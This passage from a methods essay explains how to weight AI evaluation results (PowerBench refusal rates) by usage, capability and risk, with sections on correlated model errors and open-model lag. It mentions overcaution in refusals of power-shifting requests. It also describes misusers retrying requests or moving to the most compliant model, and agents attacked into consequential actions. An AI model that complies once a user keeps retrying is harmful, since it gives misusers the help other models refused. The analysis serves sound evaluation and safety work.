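For the usage-weighted average, the researchers held the models and their weights fixed. They drew 576 requests at random from the original 576, allowing repeats, and recalculated the odds ratio. They did this 5,000 times. The interval calculated from these results shows how much the odds ratio would vary if someone wrote new requests of the same kind and sent them to the same models. It excludes 1, the value that would mean no bias, so the bias in these models' traffic is unlikely to be due to the particular requests the researchers wrote.

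Roughly speaking, the error variance of an average over models has two parts:

error variance = (variance between models) × (sum of squared weights) + (variance from the choice of requests)

Holding the models fixed removes the part of the margin of error that comes from sampling models. Writing more requests reduces only the part that comes from sampling requests, so a study that treats its models as a sample would still have a margin of error even with unlimited requests. König and colleagues distinguish statistical validity, which is whether an estimate is reliable given a finite sample, from external validity, which is whether a finding carries over to other models. The narrower interval from holding the models fixed addresses only statistical validity.

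The figures 0.91 and 0.90 are close partly by coincidence, because the mixed model defines the odds ratio differently. The equal-weighted figure comparable with 0.90 is 0.96.

An analyst could also weight by usage while treating the models as a sample, but the combination is awkward. If the 24 models were independent random draws, the equal-weighted refusal rate of 13.7% would have a standard error of 1.5 points and a rough 95% interval of 11% to 17%. The usage-weighted rate of 10.4% would have a standard error of 3.2 points and a rough interval of 4% to 17%. This calculation assumes that usage is unrelated to refusal, in which case both averages would estimate the same quantity and the equal-weighted one would be more precise. Usage weights make most sense when the models are treated as a fixed set and the aim is to describe their traffic.

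Other researchers choose between the two treatments according to what they want to find out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating the models as fixed and the test questions as a random sample. That suits a comparison of particular models, such as the paper's ranking of six models on the MMLU-Pro exam, because a reader who wants to know which of the six is best doesn't need an estimate for other models.

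*DEPART* (2026), a study of differences between languages, covers 7 models, about 18 tests and 54 languages, which gives hundreds of combinations of two factors. It treats the effects of these combinations as random because estimating each one separately would produce unstable numbers, whereas a random-effects analysis pulls poorly measured effects towards zero. Researchers who use a random effect in a regression are therefore not always claiming that the models represent a wider population.

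Even 24 models are a small sample for the usual formulas. Martorell and colleagues repeated their tests of developer country and capability with a correction for small numbers of models. The p-value for a difference between American and Chinese refusal rates rose from 0.067 to 0.081, and the p-value for the finding that more capable models are harder on AI agents rose from 0.010 to 0.021. The correction didn't change which results were statistically significant, but it doesn't account for similarities between models.

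### Models that err together

The formula for the effective number assumes independent errors, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. On PowerBench, the refusal rates of two models from the same developer differ by 3.9 points on average, compared with 8.2 for two models from different developers. This comparison has only ten same-developer pairs, but it suggests that the panel contains fewer than 24 independent pieces of evidence about how models in general behave.

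A crude correction is to treat each developer's models as copies of one another and add up their weights before squaring. OpenAI's three models then count as one, with 44.9% of the usage weight. The effective number of models falls from 5.3 to 4.1 with usage weights, and from 24 to 13.1 with equal weights.

Models from different developers also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public ranking run at Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. For 349 models on a ranking run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

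Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company and, where they had the data, between models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company. A panel of frontier models may therefore provide less independent evidence than an equal number of weaker models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned shared errors into an effective number. He had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. For k equally weighted models whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the effective number is

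k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 for Kohli's panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so adding more models of this kind would have gained little.

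Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kinds of task and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes when they scored each answer as right or wrong. When they measured how closely the models' answers matched the full spread of human opinion, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. It was worth 4.2 to 6.5 in the variety of its errors. An effective number that allows for correlation therefore depends on what the panel is meant to estimate, so a study has to state that target along with the number.

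Correlations can be much higher than Kohli's. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

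Unequal weights and correlated errors can go into one formula. If every pair of models has error correlation ρ, and S is the sum of the squared weights, then

effective number = 1 / (S + ρ × (1 − S))

The next table applies it to PowerBench. Nobody has measured the relevant correlation for PowerBench's refusal rates, so 0.1 is an invented value and 0.39 comes from Kohli's work on a different task.

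| Error correlation | Equal weights | Usage weights | Usage weights without Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 0.39 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

When errors are strongly correlated, the choice of weights has little effect on precision. If errors were independent, equal weights would preserve 24 models' worth of evidence and usage weights 5.3. At a correlation of 0.39, those figures fall to 2.4 and 2.0. An analyst who avoids usage weights only to keep more independent evidence may therefore gain very little.

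A study's margin of error may allow for some kinds of correlation between models but not others. When PowerBench resampled requests, it kept all the models' answers to each request together, so the usage-weighted interval reflects cases where many models refuse the same unusual request. The mixed model also has a term for each request, but it has no term for developers, so it treats OpenAI's three models as three separate draws from the population of models. If models from one developer share a nationality bias, the mixed model's interval of 0.81 to 1.02 is probably too narrow for a claim about models in general.

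Shared behaviour matters less for a description of traffic, where each model still counts by its use.

### Uncertain weights

All these intervals treat the traffic shares as exact, but the shares come from one month on a platform that mostly serves developers. To test how much this matters, an analyst can raise every share to a power between 0 and 1 and rescale the results to sum to 1. A power of 1 keeps the published shares, and a power of 0 makes all weights equal. At a power of 0.5, a model with 100 times another's traffic gets 10 times its weight. Intermediate powers suit an analyst who trusts the models' popularity ranking but suspects that the data exaggerate the gaps.

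| Power | Luna's weight | Effective number, approximate | Mean refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 24 | 13.7% |
| 0.25 | 9% | 21 | 13.2% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 15 | 12.4% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 9 | 11.4% |
| 1 | 40% | 5 | 10.4% |

The mean falls steadily as the power rises, so small changes in the weights change it only slightly. Someone who trusts the ranking but not the exact shares could reasonably report a refusal rate of 10% to 14%.

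The mean also depends on the accuracy of the largest share, Luna's. If the other models kept their relative proportions, the mean would fall from 11.4% with Luna's true share at 20% to 9.5% with it at 60%, or about half a percentage point for each 10 points of share.

Neither test allows for the ranking being wrong, and a ranking of models on OpenRouter may differ a good deal from one that includes ChatGPT or Gemini. A harsher test lets every share be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction. Doubling the shares of the models that refuse most and halving the rest gives the highest possible mean, 14.7%, and doing the reverse gives the lowest, 7.5%. The errors would have to correlate with refusal rates to reach either extreme, so most combinations give a mean closer to 10.4%. But the range includes the equal-weighted mean of 13.7%, so shares this uncertain would not show that the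 traffic-weighted refusal rate is lower.

These ranges show how far the average moves under stated assumptions about the weights. Unlike a confidence interval, they don't come with a probability that the true value lies inside. An analyst with several months of traffic data could get a better range by calculating the average with each month's shares.

### What to publish with a weighted average

A study helps readers most by publishing the result for each model. For effects, this means each model's odds ratio or difference, with its margin of error. Readers can recalculate all the refusal averages above from PowerBench's published refusal rates, but to recalculate the Hindi odds ratio they would need each model's refusals in Hindi by request type. The researchers plan to release the verdict on every answer, which would make that possible too.

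A study should report the source and dates of its weights and the unit of use they count, as PowerBench does. It should also report the effective number of models and the result without the heaviest model. In PowerBench, the effective number is 5.3 for both the AI-agent result and the Hindi result for disempowerment, which shows that a few models dominate both. Only the second check shows that the AI-agent result holds without Luna, while the Hindi result doesn't. If one developer has several models on the panel, leaving them all out at once is a stricter test.

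Every margin of error should come with a statement of what varied. "0.90 (0.85 to 0.95), for these 24 models and this month's traffic" is a precise claim with a narrow scope. Without that qualifier, readers could easily take the numbers for a claim about language models in general, for which the mixed model's wider interval is a better guide.

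## Weighting by capability

Traffic shares describe a past month, but readers often want to know how AI models will behave in the future. Researchers with that aim tend to focus on the most capable models, because other developers usually match them later. An average built this way weights models by capability, regardless of how many people use them.

In PowerBench, weighting by capability gives prominence to different models than weighting by usage does. Martorell and colleagues gave all 24 models two multiple-choice exams, one in graduate-level science and one covering 14 subjects, and averaged the two scores into a capability index. The index runs from 46.5 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 77.4 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.6 Luna, which handles 40% of the traffic, has the third-lowest score, 51.2. The six most capable models together handle 12.4% of the traffic.

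### Three methods and their targets

The simplest method is to average only frontier models. Each of the k models above some capability cut-off gets a weight of 1/k, and the others get zero. This measures the average behaviour of the most capable models on a given date.

Another method keeps every model but gives more capable models more weight, for instance in proportion to their capability scores. It is hard to say what this average estimates. A usage-weighted mean is the expected result for a request drawn at random, but capability scores don't count requests or anything else that could be drawn at random.

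The last method fits a line to the results plotted against capability and takes the line's value at the frontier. It estimates the expected behaviour of a model with a given capability, even if the panel contains no such model.

Applied to PowerBench's refusal rates for power-shifting requests, the methods give these results:

| Method | Mean refusal rate | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
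| Equal weights | 13.7% | 24 |
| Six most capable models only | 13.7% | 6 |
| Weights proportional to the capability index | 13.6% | 23.5 |
| Straight line, read at the highest index | 11.6% | 4.1 |
| Usage weights, for comparison | 10.4% | 5.3 |

### Frontier models as a forecast

The main argument for looking at the frontier is that it shows what many people will meet later. It has four premises:

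1. The claim is about the models that people will use some months from now.
2. Abilities now found only at the frontier reach cheaper and open models within months.
3. People will use those later models.
4. The later models will behave like today's frontier models as well as match their ability.

If all four hold, the frontier average forecasts a future usage-weighted mean. (A more capable model may also do more harm when it fails, but that is a reason to weight by risk.)

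The second premise has good support. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged frontier closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months. The lag used to be much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a machine-learning benchmark, finds that an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4.

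The lag is also longer in some fields than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test in which models interpret photos of furniture assembly.

Cheaper closed models catch up too. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 156.3 on the ECI in May 2026, almost the same as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro three months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini came within 1.3 points of GPT-5 after seven months.

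However, these lags are mostly backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) takes a new open model and finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on another index. By this method, the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because its score of 51 matched GPT-5.4's. The best closed model by then scored 60. A forecaster needs to know how long open models will take to reach 60, which equals the backward lag only if both groups keep improving at the same steady rate.

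GPT-5, released in August 2025 with an ECI of 150.0, illustrates the difference. The open models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 still scored lower in early 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April, more than eight months after GPT-5's release. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, which Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded only five months earlier. A forecast that open models would match GPT-5 in four months would have been too early, though the scores are too uncertain to establish exactly when they caught up.

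The third premise is weaker, because the best open model isn't the one most people use. Small models make up most open-model downloads. Lambert and Brand report that six small Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the tracked models of six rival developers combined. Automated downloads inflate such counts, but PowerBench's traffic also suggests that use leans toward less capable models. The average capability index is 56.2 when weighted by use and 59.3 when every model counts equally.

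### Whether refusals spread with ability

The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. A company can build a model that matches a rival's exam scores without copying the rival's safety training, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less. If safety training doesn't spread along with ability, a frontier average will overstate how safe later models are.

A direct test would compare the refusal rates of open models and the closed models they caught up with, on the same requests. PowerBench provides only indirect evidence. Its correlation between capability and refusal rate is −0.14, so capability accounts for about 2% of the variance in refusal rates. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B are half a point apart on the capability index, yet Haiku refuses 21.7% of power-shifting requests and Gemma 3.1%. Even if next year's cheap model matches today's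 frontier models on exams, its scores will therefore be of little use for predicting how often it refuses.

A model's developer is a better guide to its refusal rate than its capability is. OpenAI's three models range from 51.2 to 70.3 in capability, but their refusal rates are all between 6.8% and 9.9%. Alibaba's three models refuse between 13.2% and 16.3% of the time. Moonshot is one exception, since its Kimi K2.6 refuses almost twice as often as its Kimi K3. Even so, a frontier model's refusal rate is probably a better predictor for its own company's cheaper models than for a rival's. A forecaster could therefore start with each developer's leading model and weight it by the developer's likely traffic.

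PowerBench also gives some evidence against the objection. The Chinese models have about the same average capability as the American ones (60.4 and 58.2) and a higher average refusal rate, although Martorell and colleagues don't detect a difference in refusal rates between the countries. But this comparison is between countries, not between leaders and followers or closed and open models. The power-shifting requests also involve no explicitly illegal methods, so a model that refuses them may simply be overcautious. The results therefore don't show whether newer developers train their models to refuse plainly dangerous requests.

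### Where the frontier begins

An average over frontier models needs a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the result. The six most capable models in PowerBench refuse 13.7% of power-shifting requests on average, the same as the whole panel. The top five refuse 12.1%, and the top seven 12.2%.

The result for six is higher because Claude Haiku 4.5 is in sixth place and Gemma 4 31B in seventh. Their capability scores of 64.8 and 64.3 have 95% intervals more than 9 points wide, so the exams are too imprecise to determine which of them belongs in the top six. With Gemma in Haiku's place, the average would be 10.6%. A tester who wants a frontier average should therefore report it for several cut-offs.

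The ranking also depends on how the researchers measured capability. Martorell and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning for the exams, as they did for the main test, and Kimi K2.6 came first. On the ECI, which includes results with reasoning, GPT-5.5 is more than 6 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. PowerBench's top six are therefore the most capable models in this panel without reasoning, but not necessarily the most capable that people could use in September 2026.

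Even on one index, the leader changes quickly. The scores published by Epoch AI show the lead passing back and forth between OpenAI and Google:

| Release date | New leader | Developer | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 150.2 to 162.8 |
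| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 155.1 to 165.4 |

The lead changed hands four times in less than four months. The intervals of successive leaders overlap by more than half their width, so some of these changes may be measurement error. The rise over the whole period is clearer. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, with a score of 159.4, GPT-5 was more than 9 points behind the frontier.

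A researcher can define the frontier as all models within a fixed distance of the leader, so that small errors matter less. On 23 April, a distance of 2 points would have included three models, all from OpenAI. A distance of 4 points would have included seven models from three developers, and a distance of 5 points would have included nine models from four. The 2-point frontier describes one company's training, so only the wider ones can support a claim about leading developers in general.

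### Scores without a zero

Weights proportional to a capability score avoid the cut-off, because every model keeps some weight. They hardly change PowerBench's average. By the identity used for traffic weights, the gap from the equal-weighted mean is the correlation between capability and refusal, times the relative spread of the capability scores, times the spread of the refusal rates:

−0.14 × 0.14 × 7.11 = −0.14 points

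The relative spread of the scores is their standard deviation divided by their mean, 8.2 / 59.3, or about 0.14. Even a perfect correlation could move the average by at most about 1 point. The relative spread of traffic shares is 1.88, more than 13 times as large.

But the relative spread of capability depends on where the scale starts. Adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between models unchanged, yet it changes the mean and therefore the weights:

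| Change to every model's index | Highest weight divided by lowest | Mean refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add 100 | 1.2 | 13.7% |
| None | 1.7 | 13.6% |
| Subtract 40 | 5.8 | 13.3% |
| Subtract 46 | 63 | 13.1% |

The mean changes little here only because capability and refusal are almost unrelated. Suppose instead that models A, B and C complied with 2%, 10% and 30% of harmful requests and had capability scores of 150, 145 and 140. Weights proportional to these scores give an average of 13.7%. If the scale's zero point were 135 points higher, the scores would be 15, 10 and 5, and the average would be 9.3%. If the zero point were at C's score, the average would be 4.7%.

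A model that guessed on every question would score about 18 on PowerBench's index, so 18 is at least as good a candidate for zero ability as the score for no correct answers. Martorell and colleagues treat the index only as a ranking of the panel, because the exam questions are public and some models may have seen them in training. A ranking doesn't provide distances between models, let alone ratios.

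The ECI has no natural zero either, and GPT-5 scores exactly 150 only by convention. Weights proportional to the ECI would give GPT-5.5 Pro only about a quarter more weight than the GPT-4 of March 2023. If the convention had put GPT-5 at 50, with the same differences between models, GPT-5.5 Pro would get 2.3 times GPT-4's weight. The differences also change between estimates. Epoch AI's earlier estimate put OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 about 7 points apart, while the scores published with the later estimate put them 2.7 points apart.

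Exponential weights give the same average wherever the zero of the capability scale is set. If each model's weight is proportional to e^(kx), where x is its capability score, adding a constant to every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which disappears when they are rescaled to sum to 1. The analyst still has to choose k. At k = 0 all models count equally, and as k grows the average approaches the result of the highest-scoring model alone.

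Some measures of capability do have a natural zero. One is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A horizon of 60 minutes is twice as long as one of 30 minutes, whatever unit of time is used.

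Yet proportional weights are no less arbitrary on this scale. METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, so Opus would get 91 times the weight. With METR's previous set of tasks, the ratio was 54. Researchers who study horizons usually work with their logarithms, because horizons grow exponentially. If the weights are proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, Opus gets 4.6 times the weight of GPT-4 when the horizon is measured in minutes and 1.8 times when it is measured in seconds.

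### Reading the frontier off a fitted line

A fitted line doesn't depend on where zero falls on the capability scale. Adding 100 to every capability score shifts the line along with the models, so the fitted value for each model stays the same.

In a linear fit to the PowerBench results, the refusal rate falls by 0.12 percentage points for each point of capability. The fitted rate is 11.6% at Kimi K2.6's capability index of 77.4. If the 24 models were independent draws from a wider population, the 95% interval for that fitted rate would be roughly 4% to 19%, so the data are compatible with frontier models refusing much less or somewhat more than the average. Kimi K2.6's actual refusal rate is 17.7%.

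The height of the line is itself a weighted average of all 24 results. At capability x₀, the weight of model i is

wᵢ = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is the model's capability and x̄ is the panel's mean. These weights sum to 1, but unlike the others in this account they can be negative. With x₀ at 77.4, Kimi K2.6 has a weight of 24%, Luna −5% and Nova 2 Lite −10%. If Luna refused more often, the line would slope down more steeply and the estimate for the frontier would fall. That makes sense in a forecast based on a trend, but it rules out the result as a description of anyone's present experience.

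Martorell and colleagues fitted a trend of this kind to the bias against AI agents. The odds ratio rises by a factor of 1.20 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.36) per standard deviation of capability, and by a factor of 1.26 for power grabs alone. The average odds ratio for power grabs is 2.13, so the fitted trend implies about 1.5 for the least capable model and 3.5 for Kimi K2.6, whose capability is a little over two standard deviations above the mean.

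A forecast of 3.5 would be fragile because the trend is not significant in the check that counts every model equally. For power grabs, the q-value rises from 0.004 to 0.37 in that check. The check uses only the order of the capability scores, while the trend also depends on the distances between them.

It is also unclear whether the trend is specific to requests about power. The factor for the control requests is 1.04 and not significant, but the difference between 1.20 and 1.04 isn't significant either (p = 0.094).

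### METR's series of leading models

METR's best-known result is a trend through successive frontier models. Kwa and colleagues tested 12 frontier models and four near the frontier, released between 2019 and 2025, on 170 tasks, most of them in software. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Because the horizontal axis is time rather than capability, the line shows how fast the frontier moves.

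Each model on the line counts once, regardless of how many people used it or how long it led. This suits the goal of tracking growth in what the best available models can do, since a weaker model is irrelevant to that goal even if it is popular. When METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. One reason it left models out was that they had been far from the frontier at release and so were unlikely to change the trend. The number of state-of-the-art models in its comparison fell from 17 to 11.

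METR doesn't test every leading model, because it has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat the results as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both near the top of the ECI. Such gaps distort the doubling time only if the missing models lie systematically above or below the trend line. They matter more for estimating the frontier's level on a particular day.

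Choosing the models with the highest scores can also exaggerate the frontier's level, because some of them score highest partly by luck. The trend's slope is less sensitive to error. Kwa and colleagues point out that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction, so they trust the trend more than any single model's horizon. But the slope still depends on the tasks and the period. For models released since 2023, the new tasks shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days, partly because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and the one for GPT-5 rose.

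The doubling time also converts a lag in months into a difference in task length. If the horizon of frontier models doubles every 131 days and open models are four months behind on the same tasks, an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. Both figures come from tests of ability, so neither measures how long refusals take to spread, or whether they spread at all.

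## Weighting by risk

Weighting by risk counts each model according to how much harm its failures could do. It takes both capability and usage into account, because a more capable model can do more damage when it fails and a more widely used one has more occasions to fail.

### Expected harm

The expected harm from a model over some period is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = exposure × probability of failure × severity

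Exposure is how many people or requests meet the model in that period. Severity is how much harm follows if a failure does occur. Write eᵢ for the exposure of model i, sᵢ for its severity and yᵢ, as before, for the failure rate that a test measures. The total over all models is Σ eᵢsᵢyᵢ, and the matching average is

risk-weighted rate = Σ eᵢsᵢyᵢ / Σ eᵢsᵢ

Each model's weight is therefore proportional to its exposure times its severity. The denominator is the harm that would result if every model failed every time, so the risk-weighted rate is the share of this potential harm that the models cause.

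Suppose a harmful answer from A in the three-model example does 10 units of harm, one from B does 3 and one from C does 1. A's answers might do the most harm because A is the most capable of the three, so its instructions are the most likely to work.

| Model | Harmful requests | Compliance | Harmful answers | Severity | Expected harm | Share of expected harm | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
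| A | 900 | 2% | 18 | 10 | 180 | 85.7% | 97.0% |
| B | 90 | 10% | 9 | 3 | 27 | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| C | 10 | 30% | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 30 | | 210 | 100% | 100% |

If all three models complied with every request, the harm would be 900 × 10 + 90 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 9,280 units. The risk-weighted rate is 210 / 9,280, or about 2.3%, compared with 3.0% when weighted by usage alone and 14% when weighted equally. Model A causes about 86% of the expected harm, although it fails least often. The effective number of models is only 1.06, so the rate depends almost entirely on A.

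The risk-weighted rate can fall while harm rises. If a new version of A complies as rarely as before but does 20 units of harm per harmful answer, expected harm rises from 210 units to 390. The rate drops from 2.3% to 2.1% because A's low compliance now has more weight. The rate measures only how well the models' safeguards work where the potential harm is greatest, so anyone who wants to know how much harm models do needs the total.

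### Severe requests and dangerous models

Severity can depend on the request, the model or both. If it depends only on the request, the severity weights belong in the calculation of each model's score and don't affect how much each model counts in the average. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a test of whether models write secure code, weights each test case by severity and uses the same weights for every model, so failing a dangerous case lowers a model's score more than failing a minor one.

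PowerBench's requests vary in how many people would lose power, which is one rough sign of severity. Martorell and colleagues found that models refuse 13.8% of power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society. With equal numbers of both, models don't refuse 72.5% of the requests. If a power grab against a society counts as ten times as severe, an invented figure, the share falls to

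(1 × 86.2 + 10 × 58.7) / 11 = 61.2%

Counting requests equally therefore makes the models look more permissive than they are on requests that would affect more people. This is only an illustration, because helping with these requests may do no harm.

An average should weight models by severity when the same failure does more harm coming from one model than from another. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded the severity of AI agents' actions under attack, with no defences in place. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never took a consequential action, while GPT-4o mini took actions at several of the higher severity levels. An equal-weighted mean of the four success rates is exactly a quarter of GPT-4o mini's rate, which matches none of the models. The test covered a single suite and one family of attacks, so it doesn't show that the other three models are safe in general.

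The grades also show why low capability need not mean low harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, yet it resisted as completely as the larger ones. Using capability scores as severity weights assumes that harm grows with ability, which is plausible for advice on a difficult crime but less so for an agent that an attacker tricks into leaking a file.

### Counting the same thing twice

The failure rate must not appear in the weights, because it is already the result. Suppose an analyst decides that dangerous models deserve more attention and weights A, B and C by their usage times their compliance rate. The average becomes

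(0.90 × 2² + 0.09 × 10² + 0.01 × 30²) / (0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 30) = 21.6 / 3.0 = 7.2%

The 7.2% average is more than twice the usage-weighted mean, although no one receives more harmful answers. The calculation uses the compliance rate both as the result and as the weight, which squares it. If someone picks one of the 30 harmful answers at random, 7.2% is the expected compliance rate of the model that wrote it, but this is a poor measure of how often models comply.

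Double counting is harder to spot when a score already combines several parts of the risk. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), on how OpenAI trained models to give safe partial answers where older models would refuse outright, grades the harmfulness of answers as negligible, low, moderate or high. The grade depends on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. An answer whose worst case is moderate gets a "low" if the harm is unlikely and a "moderate" if the likelihood is non-trivial. An analyst can use such a grade as the severity factor, but multiplying it by a separate estimate of how likely a harmful answer is to cause harm would count that likelihood twice.

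Capability can also be counted twice. If a test measures how often a model completes a harmful task, a weak model already scores low because it can't do the task, so weighting the results by capability would count it again. But if the test only records whether the model refuses, the result doesn't reflect capability, so capability can reasonably go into the severity factor. If a result is already an amount of harm per request, such as 0.20 units for A (2% of 10), the correct weight is exposure alone.

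### Harms that don't add up

All these formulas assume that harms add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined this assumption for public goods, which everyone in a community shares. Economists had usually taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount is the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest, as when anyone's effort might win a single, overwhelmingly important prize.

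Harm to ordinary users adds up across models. If model A gives 18 people dangerous advice about medicines and model B gives it to nine others, 27 people have received it. These people weren't looking for the most permissive model, and better behaviour by A would help A's users whatever B did. Usage or risk weights suit such harms, as long as people keep using the same models.

Protection against deliberate misuse comes closer to following the weakest-link rule. Someone set on getting a harmful answer can take the request to the most compliant model, so one permissive developer can undo the caution of all the others. If that person knows the three models and can use all of them, the relevant figure is C's 30%. C's small share of public traffic doesn't affect which model this person will choose.

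Someone who asks all three models can do even better. If their refusals are independent, the chance that at least one complies is

1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 38%

No weighted mean can reach this figure, since the highest individual result is 30%. If the models tend to refuse the same requests, the chance is closer to 30%, but it can't be lower. Repeated attempts on one model raise the chance further.

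In PowerBench, where refusal rates range from 1.0% to 35.1%, a user refused by Grok 4.3 could turn to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Neither the equal-weighted average of 13.7% nor the usage-weighted average of 10.4% measures how much refusals would hinder that user. Martorell and colleagues recorded only the first answer to each request, so they did not measure what a persistent user could obtain. They acknowledge that their results could help people choose the wording most likely to get assistance, but judge that developers need the same results to correct the differences.

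The ability available to a misuser follows the best-shot rule. Suppose someone wants to break into a well-defended computer system and only A can write a program that works. C's 30% compliance rate is then irrelevant, because C's help would be useless. A's 2% rate is reassuring only for a single attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance that A complies at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one, but a low compliance rate can still offer little protection against someone who keeps trying.

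| Kind of harm | Relevant figure | Assumption about access | Assumption about skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to ordinary users | 3.0% of harmful requests, or 2.3% of potential harm | People stay with the model they already use | None |
| Misuse that any of the models could help with | 30%, or more with repeated attempts | The person can reach every model | The person knows or can find out which model complies, and C's help is good enough |
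| Misuse that needs A's ability | 2%, or more with repeated attempts | The person can reach A | The person can't do it without A but can carry it out with A's help |

The assumptions about access can be wrong in either direction. A company may restrict its most capable model to selected customers. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos to reduce the risk of misuse. That model's refusal rate doesn't matter for a person without access to it. But if A is an open-weight model, its measured 2% offers no protection from anyone who can retrain it.

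Choosing a permissive model also has a drawback for the misuser if that model is less capable. With severities of 10, 3 and 1 for models A, B and C, the expected harm per harmful request is 0.20 units for A and 0.30 for both B and C. The average over ordinary traffic is 0.21, so shopping around for the most harm increases the expected harm per request by less than half, even though the compliance rate rises tenfold, from 3% to 30%. In this example, reporting only compliance would overstate the advantage of shopping around.

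Most misuse probably falls between a sum and an extreme. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, analysed intermediate cases of this kind for public goods, called "weaker link" and "better shot". For AI models, a simple intermediate case is a population in which some people shop around and others don't. If 10% of harmful requests come from people who go straight to C, and the rest follow the usual shares, the overall compliance rate is

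0.90 × 3.0 + 0.10 × 30 = 5.7%

An ordinary weighted mean gives the same figure if the analyst weights each model by its share of harmful requests, which is 10.9% for C, instead of its share of all requests. A weighted mean therefore works for a known mix of requests, but it fails as a forecast when the weights depend on the results, because people intent on misuse will move to B if C becomes stricter and B doesn't.

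### Where severity figures could come from

Researchers have built several severity scales for harmful answers, but most only rank the harms. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates potential harm to users from 1 to 7, where level 7 includes death and complete financial ruin, and level 2 includes a small financial loss or a brief inconvenience. Few people would accept these levels as weights, because they would make a death only 3.5 times as bad as a brief inconvenience.

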